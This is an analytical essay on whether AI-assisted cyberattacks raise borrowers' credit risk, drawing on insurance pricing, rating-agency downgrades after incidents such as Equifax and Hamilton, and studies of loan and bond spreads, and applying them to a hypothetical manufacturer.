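In September 2026, Moody's found that cyber insurance premiums were falling while AI-assisted attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). Prices were still falling a month later, even though JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon had said that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*).

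This casts some doubt on the October warning. Insurers see claims from many companies and lose money if they charge too little, so they would have good reason to raise prices if AI were already causing much larger losses. Recamara also mentions research by the insurer Allianz that found the average severity of claims had fallen somewhat.

But premiums depend on competition as well as expected claims. When many insurers want to enter a growing market, prices can fall while losses rise. Suppose insurers collect $100 million in premiums and pay $50 million in claims, a loss ratio of 50 percent. If premiums fall by 10 percent and claims rise by 10 percent, the ratio climbs to 61 percent. The business may still be profitable, so prices can keep falling for a while. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, reported that loss ratios were rising in the US and that prices might be near their floor.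 This only partly supports Moody's, because the drop in premiums alone would have raised the ratio in the example to 56 percent. Rosanes (2026), in *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem*, reported that attacks are getting cheaper to carry out while premiums are already under pressure.

A stronger reply is that insurance prices lag behind changes in attacks. Most policies last a year, and insurers base prices largely on past claims. The NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026, so prices set that summer could hardly reflect it. If premiums are still falling after insurers have seen that autumn's claims, the objection will be much harder to answer.

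Insured companies also differ from the ones that most concern Moody's. Insurers often ask for backups and strong logins before they offer cover, which keeps out some of the weakest applicants. *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that small and mid-sized companies have been slow to buy cyber insurance. Premiums could therefore fall for well-defended companies while the danger grows for others.

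An insurer loses at most the policy limit, but a lender can lose whatever the borrower can't repay. So the first $25 million of cover might be cheap even if a $100 million loss were becoming more likely. Falling premiums are decent evidence that AI hadn't caused a surge in insured losses by the summer of 2026, but they're weak evidence about uninsured losses or badly defended borrowers.

Low prices also give borrowers a chance to buy more insurance. If the manufacturer doubled its limit to $50 million and the insurer paid in full, the same four-week outage would raise the manufacturer's leverage only to about 3.1.

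## Judging whether the damage would change the rating

An uninsured four-week outage would raise the manufacturer's leverage from 3.0 to 4.2 for a year, which looks like enough to lower its rating by a notch. But agencies rarely downgrade an issuer after an attack. Moody's rates thousands of issuers, and by mid-2024 it had changed the ratings of only 10 because of cyber incidents. In the best-documented cases from all agencies, the issuer was short of money before the attack, or the attack exposed poor management. This record is the strongest objection to the October warning, and Moody's answers it mostly with a forecast.

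### How an attack enters the rating

Rating analysts score a company on several factors, combine the scores, and adjust the result for matters the scores don't cover. Moody's *Credit implications of cyber risk will hinge on business disruptions, reputational effects* (2019) lists cost structure, market position, profitability, leverage and coverage (earnings relative to interest owed) among the scores that a serious attack could lower. Moody's analysts consider these effects alongside every other risk the issuer faces, so an attack doesn't lower a rating by a fixed number of notches.

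How long the damage lasts matters as much as how bad it gets. An agency will often overlook one bad year if it expects leverage to recover, and agencies commonly publish the conditions that would lead them to downgrade an issuer. Suppose Moody's rates the manufacturer Baa3, the lowest investment grade, and has announced that it could downgrade the company if leverage stays above 3.5. If the company repays none of its extra debt in the following year, the outages described earlier might turn out like this:

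| Scenario | Leverage in the year of the attack | Leverage a year later | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week outage, $25 million of insurance | 3.6 | 3.1 | No change |
| Four-week outage, no insurance | 4.2 | 3.2 | Negative outlook |
| All sales stop for five weeks, no insurance | 5.7 | 3.4 | Negative outlook, perhaps a downgrade |
| Four-week outage, no insurance, 5 percent of sales lost for good | 4.2 | 3.9 | Downgrade |

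The responses are guesses, but they show why permanently losing customers can hurt a rating more than a longer shutdown. All of them could change if the manufacturer were about to run out of cash, because Moody's wouldn't wait a year to see whether leverage recovered.

An agency can also mark an issuer down for poor management before any attack. S&P Global says its analysts use meetings with a company's management to judge how well prepared the company is, and that they contact management again when they learn of an incident. Governance is hard to judge from outside, but one warning sign is a chief information security officer who leaves quickly. S&P Global noted that a quarter of these officers stay in the job for only one year.

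In 2019, Moody's expected to reflect cyber risk in its ratings well before the effects of a major attack were fully visible in an issuer's results. If agencies regularly did this for issuers that nobody had attacked yet, weak defenses alone could lower a rating, as the headlines about the October report suggested. Public examples of this are hard to find, and in all the well-documented cases the agency acted after an incident. Poor security may still have held down some ratings as one consideration among many, but nobody outside the agencies can count those.

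### From natural disasters to heat maps

Moody's has paid more attention to cyber risk over the past decade. Volz reported in *Cyber Attacks on Private Sector a Growing Corporate Credit Risk* that in 2015 Moody's did not treat attacks as a principal driver of ratings. The agency compared them to natural disasters, because analysts can't easily predict how long either will last or how severe it will be. An attack was one of several events that might set off the scenarios in its stress tests.

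By 2019, Moody's was scoring 35 sectors by judging how vulnerable the median issuer in each was to a cyberattack and how much damage an attack could do. It ignored the firewalls, backups and insurance that individual issuers might have. Banks, securities firms, market infrastructure providers and hospitals were in the highest-risk group.

The version of the heat map in Moody's *Our heat map shows sectors with $7.1 trillion in debt* (2024) scores 71 sectors. Exposure, meaning a sector's importance to the economy and its dependence on digital technology, makes up 60 percent of the score. The other 40 percent reflects defenses, meaning how well organizations protect their networks, follow good security practice and govern cyber risk.

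Suppose Moody's scored exposure and defenses from 1 (low risk) to 4 (very high risk) and took a weighted average. A bank with an exposure of 4 and excellent defenses, scored 1, would get 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.8. A telecommunications company with the same exposure and weak defenses, scored 3, would get 3.6. Moody's explains the difference between the two sectors in roughly this way. It considers both highly exposed, but telecommunications companies were 2.5 times as likely as banks to have unfixed KEVs. With its exposure at 4, the bank could not score below 2.8, however much it spent on security.

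Moody's raised its risk score for 16 of the 71 sectors in 2024 and lowered it for five. The two highest categories then held $28 trillion of the $82 trillion of debt it rated, or 34 percent. The share was 28 percent in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The increase partly reflects greater use of digital technology, but Moody's had also started to put more emphasis on exposure. Moody's gave this change in emphasis as one reason for the five reductions, and the change may have contributed to some of the increases too.

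Manufacturing moved from moderate to high risk, partly because manufacturers ranked in the bottom fifth for protecting the edges of their networks. That gives an analyst a reason to question the hypothetical manufacturer closely, but it doesn't change the company's rating, because Moody's assigns these risk scores to whole sectors and an issuer may be much safer or weaker than its peers.

Even issuers in the riskiest sectors have kept good ratings after bad experiences. T-Mobile USA and AT&T had both suffered costly attacks, but in November 2024 Moody's rated each Baa2 with a stable outlook. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Delta Air Lines' computers, causing the kind of outage that an attacker might. Delta needed more than a week to resume normal operations, but in November Moody's rated it Baa3 with a positive outlook.

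### Ratings that changed after an incident

Nine of the better-known cases involve four agencies. S&P and Fitch Ratings, the third large international agency, use a slightly different scale from Moody's. Their top grade is AAA, and their BBB− corresponds to Moody's Baa3.

| Issuer | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Altegrity, a US background-check company | Moody's, 2014 | Downgrade to Caa3 |
| Bank of Valletta, Malta | S&P, 2019 | BBB to BBB− |
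| Equifax, a US credit bureau | Moody's, 2019 | Outlook from stable to negative; rating still Baa1 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | Moody's, 2024 | Baa1 to Baa3, negative outlook |
| Ascension, a US hospital group | Moody's, 2024 | Outlook from stable to negative; rating still Aa2 |
| Palomar Health, California | Fitch | Downgrade |
| Frederick Health, Maryland | Fitch, 2025 | BBB+ to BBB |
| City of Hamilton, Canada | S&P, 2025 | AAA to AA+ |
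| Lotte Card, South Korea | Korea Ratings, 2026 | Lower score for risk management |

In May 2019, Moody's responded to Equifax's breach by changing its outlook on the company, but affirmed the Baa1 rating. A Moody's spokesperson told CNBC that this was the first time the agency had named cyber risk as a factor in an outlook change. People often mistake it for the first downgrade over a breach, and the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Moody's Downgrading of Equifax Is a Message to Boards* encourages the mistake. Almost five years before the Equifax decision, Moody's had downgraded Altegrity after a breach, but the new rating of Caa3, only two steps from the bottom of the scale, suggests that Altegrity had other serious problems.

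Moody's worried that Equifax would have too little cash to pay down its debt. The agency expected free cash flow of only about $150 million a year for a few years, less than half the level before the breach, partly because of the $690 million charge for lawsuits and fines and partly because of the cost of better security. MeriTalk quotes Moody's estimate that Equifax would spend about $400 million on cybersecurity in 2019, the same in 2020, and $250 million in 2021. That adds up to $1.05 billion, more than the charge, though Equifax would have spent some of it anyway. If a company neglects security for years, the cost of fixing it may therefore hurt its rating for longer than the attack does.

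Hospitals appear often in the table because many have thin finances. Fitch Ratings' *Recent Cyberattacks Highlight Credit Risk to Vulnerable NFP Hospitals* (2025) notes that most attacks on nonprofit hospitals had not materially affected their credit quality. Fitch acted on Palomar and Frederick partly because of cyber incidents, but both were relatively small and had weak balance sheets. It also cited Frederick's slow financial recovery. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that in January 2025 a Fitch official called Palomar the first hospital downgraded in a decision tied to a cyberattack. That can be true only of Fitch's own ratings, because two months earlier Moody's had described its Mount Sinai downgrade as related to a cyber event.

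According to Dyrda (2026) in *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk*, Fitch still held this view of the sector in August 2026, when it linked breaches to the ratings of financially vulnerable providers. Geller (2026) reported in *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* that Fitch's analysts argued resilience matters more than prevention.

Hamilton, Ontario, lost its top rating even though it had plenty of money. In February 2024, ransomware hit most of the city's systems, and the city refused to pay the ransom. S&P still affirmed the AAA rating that October. In its report, published by the City of Hamilton (2024), S&P called management's response "nimble" and said the city was rebuilding its operations from extensive backups. S&P knew the accounts were late but didn't yet consider the delay serious enough for a downgrade.

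A year later, Hamilton's latest audited accounts were still those for 2022. S&P had also learned that the city couldn't recover its data from backups "in several instances", according to the Hamilton Independent's *City of Hamilton's credit rating downgraded as fallout from 2024 cyberattack continues*. In October 2025, S&P cut the rating by one notch, to AA+. It blamed weak financial management, including poor disclosure and risk management, and warned of another cut if the gaps persist, according to passages quoted in The Public Record's *S&P strips Hamilton of top credit rating, warns further downgrades possible* (2025).

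Hamilton's mayor replied that the attack had delayed reporting but had not weakened the city's finances. S&P's figures support her claim about the finances. The city had enough liquidity to cover its annual debt payments nine times over, so an analyst who looked only at leverage and liquidity would have missed the downgrade. But lenders can't confirm that a borrower is healthy without up-to-date accounts, so the delay was itself a credit problem. The insurer had also concluded that the attack was preventable, because the city lacked the second login check that the insurance policy required.

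Management also mattered at two financial firms that Park describes. S&P downgraded Bank of Valletta after an attack because of operational risks and weak governance. Korea Ratings responded more mildly to a breach at Lotte Card, which disclosed in August 2025 that the information of about 2.97 million customers had been exposed. In March 2026, the agency lowered the company's score for risk management, one factor in its regular assessment. Park doesn't report a change in the rating itself. The agency is now looking for more objective measures of cyber risk to supplement its analysts' judgment. Such measures would make the scores easier to compare.

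### How rarely an attack costs a notch

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Moody's had made 19 rating changes at 10 issuers because of cyber incidents by mid-2024. An agency may change one issuer's rating several times as the damage becomes clearer, so the number of issuers is the better figure to compare with the number of victims. According to second-hand summaries of later Moody's research, the agency has downgraded 14 issuers in total, three of them in a single year.

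An analyst can turn the three downgrades into a rough rate. If 7 percent of the 9,500 issuers in Moody's patching study suffer an attack each year, there are about 665 victims:

3 / (0.07 × 9,500) = 0.0045

That is roughly one downgrade for every 200 issuers attacked.

This calculation is approximate. The sample of 9,500 comes from Moody's April 2026 report, while the 7 percent may describe a different group of issuers in different years. Some of the three downgrades may have followed attacks from an earlier year. The 7 percent may also include attacks too minor to matter to a lender. If only 3 percent of issuers suffer a damaging attack, there are 285 victims a year and the rate is about one downgrade for every 95 victims. With only three downgrades, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 75 to one in 1,100, even if the other figures were exact.

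Moody's count could also miss some of the harm, because an analyst has to decide whether an attack contributed to a downgrade. Suppose agencies downgrade 8 percent of all issuers in an ordinary year. About 53 of the 665 victims would then be downgraded even if the attacks did no damage, and that number could easily vary by seven or so by chance. If attacks caused another five downgrades that analysts blamed on weak sales, nobody would notice them in the totals. A better test would compare each victim over several years with similar issuers that weren't attacked.

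Still, only a great deal of hidden harm would make downgrades common. In the earlier example, the invented company that planned to sell $500 million of bonds had a one-in-ten chance of a downgrade after a damaging attack. A chance of one in 100 would be closer to Moody's record, and would cut the company's expected extra interest from $10,000 a year to $1,000.

### Moody's reply

In 2024, Moody's acknowledged that the number was small. It explained that the organizations it rates are generally large and well prepared for the costs of an attack, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But it expected more harm to credit as attacks became more severe and expensive, and as technologies such as generative AI spread. Leroy Terrelonge of Moody's thought the costs could eventually strain leverage and credit quality if the trends continued and organizations didn't protect themselves.

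The size of rated issuers helps explain the record, but it also limits how widely the warning applies. If AI-assisted attacks mostly hurt small organizations, much of the damage will fall on unrated borrowers. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Moody's also expected attackers' search for bigger ransoms to increase the risk to the issuers it rates.

Moody's made a similar forecast in 2019, warning that larger and more frequent attacks could weaken the most exposed organizations in the coming years. It then knew of at least one downgrade after a breach. The forecast was right about the direction, but five years later Moody's had still changed the ratings of only 10 issuers.

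The three downgrades in one year are weak evidence that the pace has increased since mid-2024. If Moody's changed the ratings of nine issuers between early 2019 and mid-2024, it averaged about 1.7 a year. At that rate, three or more changes would occur by chance in about one year out of four.

Moody's point about severity is stronger than this history suggests, because a moderate increase in losses can cause a large increase in downgrades. Suppose an agency downgrades a company only if an attack costs it more than 25 percent of its yearly EBITDA. Of 1,000 victims, 5 lose more than that, another 5 lose between 17 and 25 percent, and the rest lose less. If every loss grew by half, the second group would also lose more than 25 percent, and the number of downgrades would double from 5 to 10.

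Even so, cyberattacks lead to very few downgrades now. If AI doubled both the number of damaging attacks and the share that led to a downgrade, Moody's would go from three such downgrades a year to 12, or about one in every 800 issuers in its sample. For cyberattacks to become a common cause of downgrades, AI would have to increase the danger far more than this, or cause damage to many issuers at once.

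### What the agencies expected from AI in 2026

The agencies that wrote about AI and cyber risk in 2026 did not predict downgrades across the board. In its May report on banks, Moody's called the credit effects of the new AI models "manageable for now". Banks have invested in security for years under close supervision, and their median time to fix a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) was 69 days, compared with 87 for all sectors. Moody's also doubted that any single flaw found by AI would bring down a bank.

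Moody's was more worried about a long outage. A manufacturer that stops work for a month loses sales, but a bank in the same position could also lose its depositors' confidence, and with it the money it needs to operate. It warned that a severe ransomware attack could threaten a bank's creditworthiness in this way. Smaller banks are more vulnerable because they have fewer resources for defense. Any increase in security spending would also take a larger share of their profits.

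S&P put more weight on management. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its analysts wrote in May that AI had changed how quickly and widely weaknesses come to light, but not what good security looks like. For credit, they thought the key question was usually whether the people who govern AI at a company have "operational authority" or can only advise. S&P also expected attacks to affect credit through insurance, as insurers add exclusions for AI-related losses and charge more for cover.

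S&P cited research that found governance failures cost more than purely technical ones. Hamilton's downgrade fits that finding, since its late accounts hurt its rating more than the original outage did. But governance is the hardest part of a rating for outsiders to check. A company can give its security chief a seat on the executive committee without fixing its old servers any faster, so an analyst should look for evidence that the chief can stop a risky project or pay for a repair.

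Morningstar DBRS, a smaller international agency, expected AI to widen the gap between strong and weak European banks over time. Traders Union's *Morningstar DBRS flags AI cyber risk shift for European banks* reports that the agency was most concerned about banks with low profits, old systems or complicated outsourcing. Moody's made a similar forecast in October, that organizations that patch poorly would fall further behind. But low profits already count against a bank's rating. If a bank can't afford new systems because it earns too little, an analyst who deducts a notch for each problem may be counting the same weakness twice.

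Between Moody's warning of October 19 and early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced a downgrade over an AI-assisted attack. That is only slight evidence against the warning, because agencies can be slow to act. About 20 months passed between Equifax's announcement of its breach and the change in its outlook, and Hamilton's downgrade took just as long. But Travelex, which was already deep in debt, lost its rating grade within about two months. If the attacks of autumn 2026 did lasting harm to issuers with reasonable finances, the rating changes might not come until 2027 or 2028.

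### The manufacturer's chance of a downgrade

The manufacturer's chance of a damaging attack was 14 percent a year, according to the working estimate. If the manufacturer were a typical rated issuer, about one damaging attack in 100 would lead to a downgrade. Its chance of losing a rating notch because of an attack would then be 0.14 × 0.01, or 0.14 percent a year, about one in 700.

That is probably too low for a company with old flaws on its network and leverage only half a point below Moody's assumed limit. Suppose one damaging attack in five stops most of the company's production for several weeks, and in a quarter of those cases the company permanently loses customers or runs short of cash. One attack in 20 would then lead to a downgrade, so the chance of a downgrade would be 0.14 × 0.05, or 0.7 percent a year and about 3.4 percent over five years. With the bad-case 22 percent chance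 of an attack, the chance of a downgrade would be 1.1 percent a year. A negative outlook would be more likely than a downgrade in every case.

The analyst can narrow this range by reading the agency's latest report on the company, especially the published conditions for a downgrade, how close the company is to meeting them, and whether the outlook is already negative. Hamilton's experience suggests also checking whether the finance department could produce audited accounts on time if attackers destroyed its main accounting system and some of the backups failed, since agencies' ratios won't cover this.

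## Turning a weaker credit standing into a borrowing cost

If an attack led agencies to downgrade the manufacturer by one notch, most of its interest payments would stay the same until it had to borrow again. Lenders could also charge the company more because they think its security is weak, whatever its rating. Research on loans and bonds has found signs of both. The increases after an attack are larger and better documented, while the best estimate of what lenders charge before one is only 4 to 13 basis points.

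### How a downgrade reaches the interest bill

Suppose the manufacturer sells five-year fixed-rate bonds at 5.5 percent and Moody's lowers its rating two years later. The company still pays 5.5 percent, but investors who want to sell the bonds have to accept a lower price. If the market spread rises by 50 basis points, a bond with three years left loses roughly 1.5 percent of its value (three years × 0.5 percent). The company pays more only when the bonds mature and it refinances them by selling new ones.

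Some debt reprices sooner. Certain bonds have a step-up clause, which raises the interest rate by a set amount for each notch the issuer's rating falls. Many bank loans have performance pricing, a schedule that ties the interest rate to the borrower's rating or to a ratio such as leverage. In the sample of US corporate loans used in Huang and Wang's *Do Banks Price Firms’ Data Breaches?* (2021), 42 percent had performance pricing. An uninsured four-week outage would raise the manufacturer's leverage from 3.0 to 4.2, so a schedule based on leverage would raise its interest rate even if Moody's didn't downgrade it.

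An agency could also downgrade a company for weak security before any attack, but the few well-documented cases all followed an incident. S&P analysts Crawford, Kesh and colleagues (2022) reported that the agency had taken just over 50 negative actions in ten months because of poor risk management, culture or oversight. Cyberattacks led to only a small share of these.

### What a notch cost in 2026

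An analyst can use bond indices to estimate how much a one-notch downgrade adds to borrowing costs. On September 7, 2026, US corporate bonds rated BBB, the equivalent of Moody's Baa, paid an average of 99 basis points more than government bonds, according to the *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. "Option-adjusted" means the spread accounts for some issuers' right to repay early.

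Spreads for the neighboring grades are from the same family of indices, published in YCharts' *US Corporate A Option-Adjusted Spread* and *US High Yield BB Option-Adjusted Spread*. YCharts' *US Corporate BBB Option-Adjusted Spread* gives the long-term average for BBB.

| Rating | Spread in 2026 (basis points) | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 (May 7) | 124 |
| BBB (Baa) | 99 (September 7) | 190 |
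| BB (Ba) | 174 (April 23) | 342 |

The middle of one letter grade is three notches from the middle of the next, so dividing the difference in their spreads by three gives a rough cost per notch. In 2026, each notch added about 11 basis points between A and BBB, and 25 between BBB and BB. Using long-term average spreads, each notch added 22 and 51 basis points, respectively. The 2026 spreads come from different months, but the BBB spread was 109 basis points in March and hadn't moved much by September.

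A one-notch downgrade would take the manufacturer from Baa3 to Ba1, out of investment grade. The estimated increase in its spread is about 50 basis points based on long-term averages, and about half that based on the 2026 figures. The true cost could be higher than either estimate, because some funds and insurers face limits on holding debt below investment grade, which makes this notch more expensive than those around it.

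A one-notch downgrade raises borrowing costs far more at the bottom of the rating scale. In late November, bonds rated CCC paid over 1,200 basis points more than government bonds, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). CCC is about six notches below BB, so each notch between them added well over 100 basis points on average. The same downgrade would therefore add much more to a weak borrower's costs than to a strong one's, if the weak borrower could still find a lender.

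### The manufacturer's extra interest

Assume that the manufacturer's spread rises by 50 basis points and that a third of its $720 million of debt matures each year. In the first year, it refinances $240 million:

$240 million × 0.005 = $1.2 million a year

The extra interest rises to $2.4 million in the second year and $3.6 million in the third, when all the debt carries the higher spread. The third-year amount is 1.5 percent of the company's yearly EBITDA of $240 million, an unwelcome expense that wouldn't endanger the company.

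If lenders charge for weak security in advance, the manufacturer pays $3.6 million every year whether or not anyone attacks it, but if they charge only after a severe attack, it will probably never pay. Suppose that attackers hit 7 percent of issuers a year and one attack in ten is severe. The chance of a severe attack is then 0.7 percent a year, which is coincidentally the same as the manufacturer's chance of a downgrade in the earlier estimate. A severe attack causes the same $56.9 million loss as the uninsured four-week outage.

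| | Lenders charge before any attack | Lenders charge only after a severe attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying the higher spread | 100% | 0.7% |
| Extra interest, once all debt is refinanced | $3.6 million a year | $3.6 million a year |
| Expected extra interest | $3.6 million | about $25,000 |
| Expected direct loss from a severe attack | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |

If lenders charge for weak security before any attack, the manufacturer's extra interest is nine times its expected direct loss from severe attacks. Its treasurer could justify a large security budget from the interest savings alone. If lenders raise rates only after an attack, the expected extra interest is about 6 percent of the expected direct loss, and a warning about borrowing costs would draw attention to the smaller problem.

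These conclusions hold under some changes to the assumptions. The $25,000 covers a single year of higher interest. If the spread stayed 50 basis points higher for five years after all the debt was refinanced, the expected cost would be about $126,000, still less than a third of the expected direct loss. Using the manufacturer's own 14 percent chance of an attack would double both the expected interest and the expected direct loss, leaving the ratio unchanged. Whether lenders charge in advance, and how much, matters more than these assumptions.

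### What banks charged after data breaches

Huang and Wang studied 1,081 loans made between 2003 and 2016 to US public companies, excluding financial firms. Their sample includes 139 companies that reported a data breach between 2005 and 2014. They paired breached companies with others that had a similar estimated chance of a breach, based on characteristics such as size, debt and profitability.

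They then compared how loan terms changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average spread rises from 180 to 230 basis points at breached companies, but from 180 to 190 at the others. The breached companies' spread rose by 50 basis points, but 10 of that probably reflects changes in the whole market, so the estimated effect of the breach is 40 basis points.

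The actual result was close to this invented one. In the year after a breach, spreads rose about 22 percent, or 40 basis points, more at breached companies than at the others. On the average loan of $923 million, that came to $3.7 million a year. The two groups' spreads hadn't differed significantly in the year before the breach, which makes it less likely that lenders were already losing confidence in the breached companies.

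The sample is small, so the estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 7 to 72 basis points. The increase also seems to have faded. From the second year on, the estimated difference was under 4 percent and statistically insignificant, although the paper's text describes it as significant. The data are still consistent with a lasting increase of up to about 33 basis points.

Banks tightened other terms for longer. In the first year after a breach, loans to breached companies became 11 percentage points more likely to require collateral, property the lender can take if the borrower defaults. They also came with about 0.8 more covenants, compared with an average of just under three. Both effects persisted in later years. For a company like the manufacturer, an extra covenant could matter more than a temporary increase in interest, because it might prevent the company from drawing on its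 credit line in the next emergency.

Only 27 percent of the breaches involved hacking or malware. A larger share, 31 percent, involved portable devices such as laptops, which AI doesn't make easier to steal. Spreads rose more after criminal breaches than after other kinds, so the average may understate the effect of a cyberattack. But a 22 percent increase on the BBB spread of September 2026 would add only 22 basis points, less than half the increase used in the manufacturer's example.

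Binfare (2020) studied breaches at public companies between 2005 and 2015 and reached a similar estimate: spreads were 15 to 20 percent larger, and covenants were tighter. The effect was greater after malicious attacks and at companies that were less attentive to risk management. Binfare describes the higher costs as persistent, so the two studies differ on how long the increase lasts. Their similar estimates also support each other less than they seem to, because the studies cover much the same years and probably many of the same breaches.

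A breach might raise a company's spread by reducing its earnings, which makes default more likely. Huang and Wang found that breached companies lost major customers and market share, which supports this explanation. A breach can also reveal poor management that banks hadn't noticed. Companies with a strong reputation for technology had larger increases in spread than other breached companies, as one would expect if the news surprised their banks. But an underlying problem that the researchers couldn't measure, such as a badly handled merger, might have caused both the breach and the higher spread.

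Banks may overreact to dramatic events. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, found that banks charged companies near a recent natural disaster significantly more than other borrowers. The difference shrank over time and was greater when the disaster received more media coverage or the loan officers were closer to it. They attribute this to salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is most noticeable. A breach that makes the news could have the same effect, which would explain why the increase in Huang and Wang's data faded within two years.

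A short-lived increase affects only companies that borrow while it lasts. If the manufacturer refinanced $240 million in the year after an attack at a rate 40 basis points higher, it would pay an extra $960,000 a year until that debt matured, even if banks had stopped charging new borrowers the higher rate long before. If it had refinanced a year earlier, it might pay nothing extra.

### What investors charged hacked governments

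Cities, counties and states borrow on the municipal bond market. Curti, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *City Hall Has Been Hacked!*, matched records of breaches by outsiders to 9,625 local governments that had sold at least one bond since 2003. Like Huang and Wang, they measured what happened after an attack, using the prices of existing bonds and the yields on new ones.

Existing bonds lost an average of 18 basis points, or 0.18 percent, in price relative to similar bonds between 30 days before a breach became public and 30 days after. Yields on new bonds were 10 to 13 basis points higher for breached governments than for similar governments that hadn't suffered a breach, and the difference lasted for more than three years.

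A 0.18 percent fall in the price of a bond with about six years to run raises its yield by only about 3 basis points, so the immediate reaction was much smaller than the increase on new bonds. Investors may have taken time to appreciate the damage, or something else about the breached governments may have changed. The governments' spending rose by 2.8 percent within a year and by about 5 percent after three years. Curti and colleagues think repairs and lawsuits probably caused this, but their data cover only total spending, so part of the increase could have other causes.

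The estimates have since come down. The Chicago Fed's *Exposure to Cyber Risk and Inadequate Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024), which summarizes a related working paper, estimates that borrowing costs on new bonds rise by 6 to 7 basis points and that prices of existing bonds fall by 8.3 basis points. It estimates the extra interest at nearly $60 million a year across all the affected governments.

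The true effect could also be larger, because the governments hurt most by a breach may have put off borrowing, leaving those hurt less to sell bonds. Ransomware attacks are closer to what worries Moody's, but the 2023 version included only 235 of them, too few to analyze new bonds. Prices of existing bonds fell by about 13 basis points after these attacks, less than after data breaches, possibly because many victims restored their systems from backups or paid the ransom.

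Other studies of municipal bonds disagree even about whether cyberattacks raise or lower yields. Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2023) found that after the media covered attacks on counties, yields on new bonds rose and the counties sold fewer bonds. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites their estimate that 1 percent more attacks adds 3.7 to 5.9 basis points to yields. That estimate can hardly hold for large changes, since a doubling of attacks would then add more than two percentage points. The same review reports that Jensen and Paine (2023) found no immediate change in the yields of hacked towns, but a decline over the next 24 months as the towns spent more on information technology. If that is right, an attack can eventually make a borrower safer by forcing it to fix its defenses.

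Unlike companies, governments can raise taxes to cover a loss, so these figures don't apply directly to a manufacturer. But they suggest that even a successful attack on a city usually adds far less than 50 basis points to its borrowing costs.

### What lenders charge before an attack

The study most relevant to the headline claim is a 2026 *Journal of Corporate Finance* article by Choi, Degryse and Smedts, which they summarize in *Pricing cyber risks in credit markets*. They analyzed 5,957 US syndicated loans (loans provided jointly by several lenders) to 1,714 borrowers between 2012 and 2018. To estimate a company's cyber risk, they scored how closely the risk section of its annual report resembled those of companies that later suffered major breaches.

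When a borrower's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between observations, its loan spread rose by 4 to 13 basis points. If lenders charged the manufacturer that much more on all its debt, it would pay an extra $0.3 million to $0.9 million a year. That cost would be certain and roughly as large as the manufacturer's expected direct loss from severe attacks, so it would be worth the treasurer's attention, but it is much less than the $3.6 million in the example.

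Lenders charged a company more when its own risk increased, but they didn't seem to charge for lasting differences between companies, such as those between technological leaders and laggards. A company whose security had always been poor might therefore pay no more than a careful competitor, even though Moody's is most concerned about this kind of lasting weakness.

The score also measures what companies write, which is only loosely related to how well they protect themselves. A company may add a paragraph about hackers because its lawyers asked for one or because it has started selling online. In the second case, the new business could raise the company's spread for reasons unrelated to security.

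Lenders charged for cyber risk only if they discussed their own cyber risk with investors. Banks charged more for it than other kinds of lenders did. Cyber insurance didn't reduce a borrower's spread, possibly because policies cover only part of the loss and riskier companies are more likely to buy them. But the study counted a company as insured only if its managers mentioned insurance alongside cybersecurity on an earnings call, so it will have missed companies that bought a policy but didn't mention it.

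*Cybersecurity Risk and Bank Loan Contracting* (Sheneman, 2025) also found that companies with higher cyber risk paid more for loans before any attack. The relationship was weaker for borrowers with high-quality information technology and stronger where lenders faced less competition. Some of the higher cost may therefore reflect lenders' ability to charge more when a borrower has few alternatives.

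Sheneman also looked at the prices at which investors trade existing loans. After successful attacks, prices fell for borrowers that had already seemed risky and rose for those that had seemed safe. If lenders had fully charged for the risk in advance, an attack on a risky borrower should have surprised investors less. The result also seems to conflict with Huang and Wang's finding that companies with a strong reputation for technology suffered the largest increases. But the two studies measure different things, and a company can be famous for its technology and still be easy to attack.

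The preprint *Cybersecurity Risk and the Cost of Debt* reports a similar link between cyber risk and borrowing costs, based on US public companies' earnings calls from 2002 to 2022. Managers often discuss cyber risk because their company has just had an incident, so the results may combine what lenders charge before an attack with what they charge after one.

The largest estimate comes from research on laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. UT Arlington's *Study* (2025), a university announcement, says that companies in states with these laws pay an average of 39 basis points more on their loans, or about $2.7 million a year. They pay more even if they haven't been attacked, which suggests that lenders think ahead. But the laws make a future breach more expensive for all companies, not just those with weak defenses. UT Arlington says that companies with strong security often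 get better terms, but doesn't say how much better.

Timing could also have affected the result. Curti and colleagues note that most states passed their first law of this kind between 2005 and 2008, just before or during a financial crisis that raised loan spreads everywhere. Researchers can account for this by comparing states within the same year, but then they have to rely on the few states that acted late.

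### Choosing a figure for one borrower

None of these studies tests Moody's claim directly by comparing the spreads of borrowers that have old KEVs with those of similar borrowers that don't. Most of the loans and bonds date from before 2020, when AI agents weren't yet breaking into computer systems. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez had Bitsight's ratings, but they estimated the effect on share prices and default risk rather than on interest.

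An analyst can still check whether a proposed charge is reasonable. According to the OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world*, corporate spreads now mainly compensate investors for expected losses from default. If lenders expect to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, an extra 50 basis points would cover an additional default risk of

0.005 / 0.60 = 0.0083

or 0.83 percentage points a year. With a 14 percent chance of a damaging attack, about one attack in 17 would have to bankrupt the manufacturer to justify that charge. Moody's record suggests that only about one damaging attack in 100 leads even to a downgrade. An extra 4 basis points would require one bankruptcy in about 210 attacks, which is easier to believe for a company with high leverage and limited cash.

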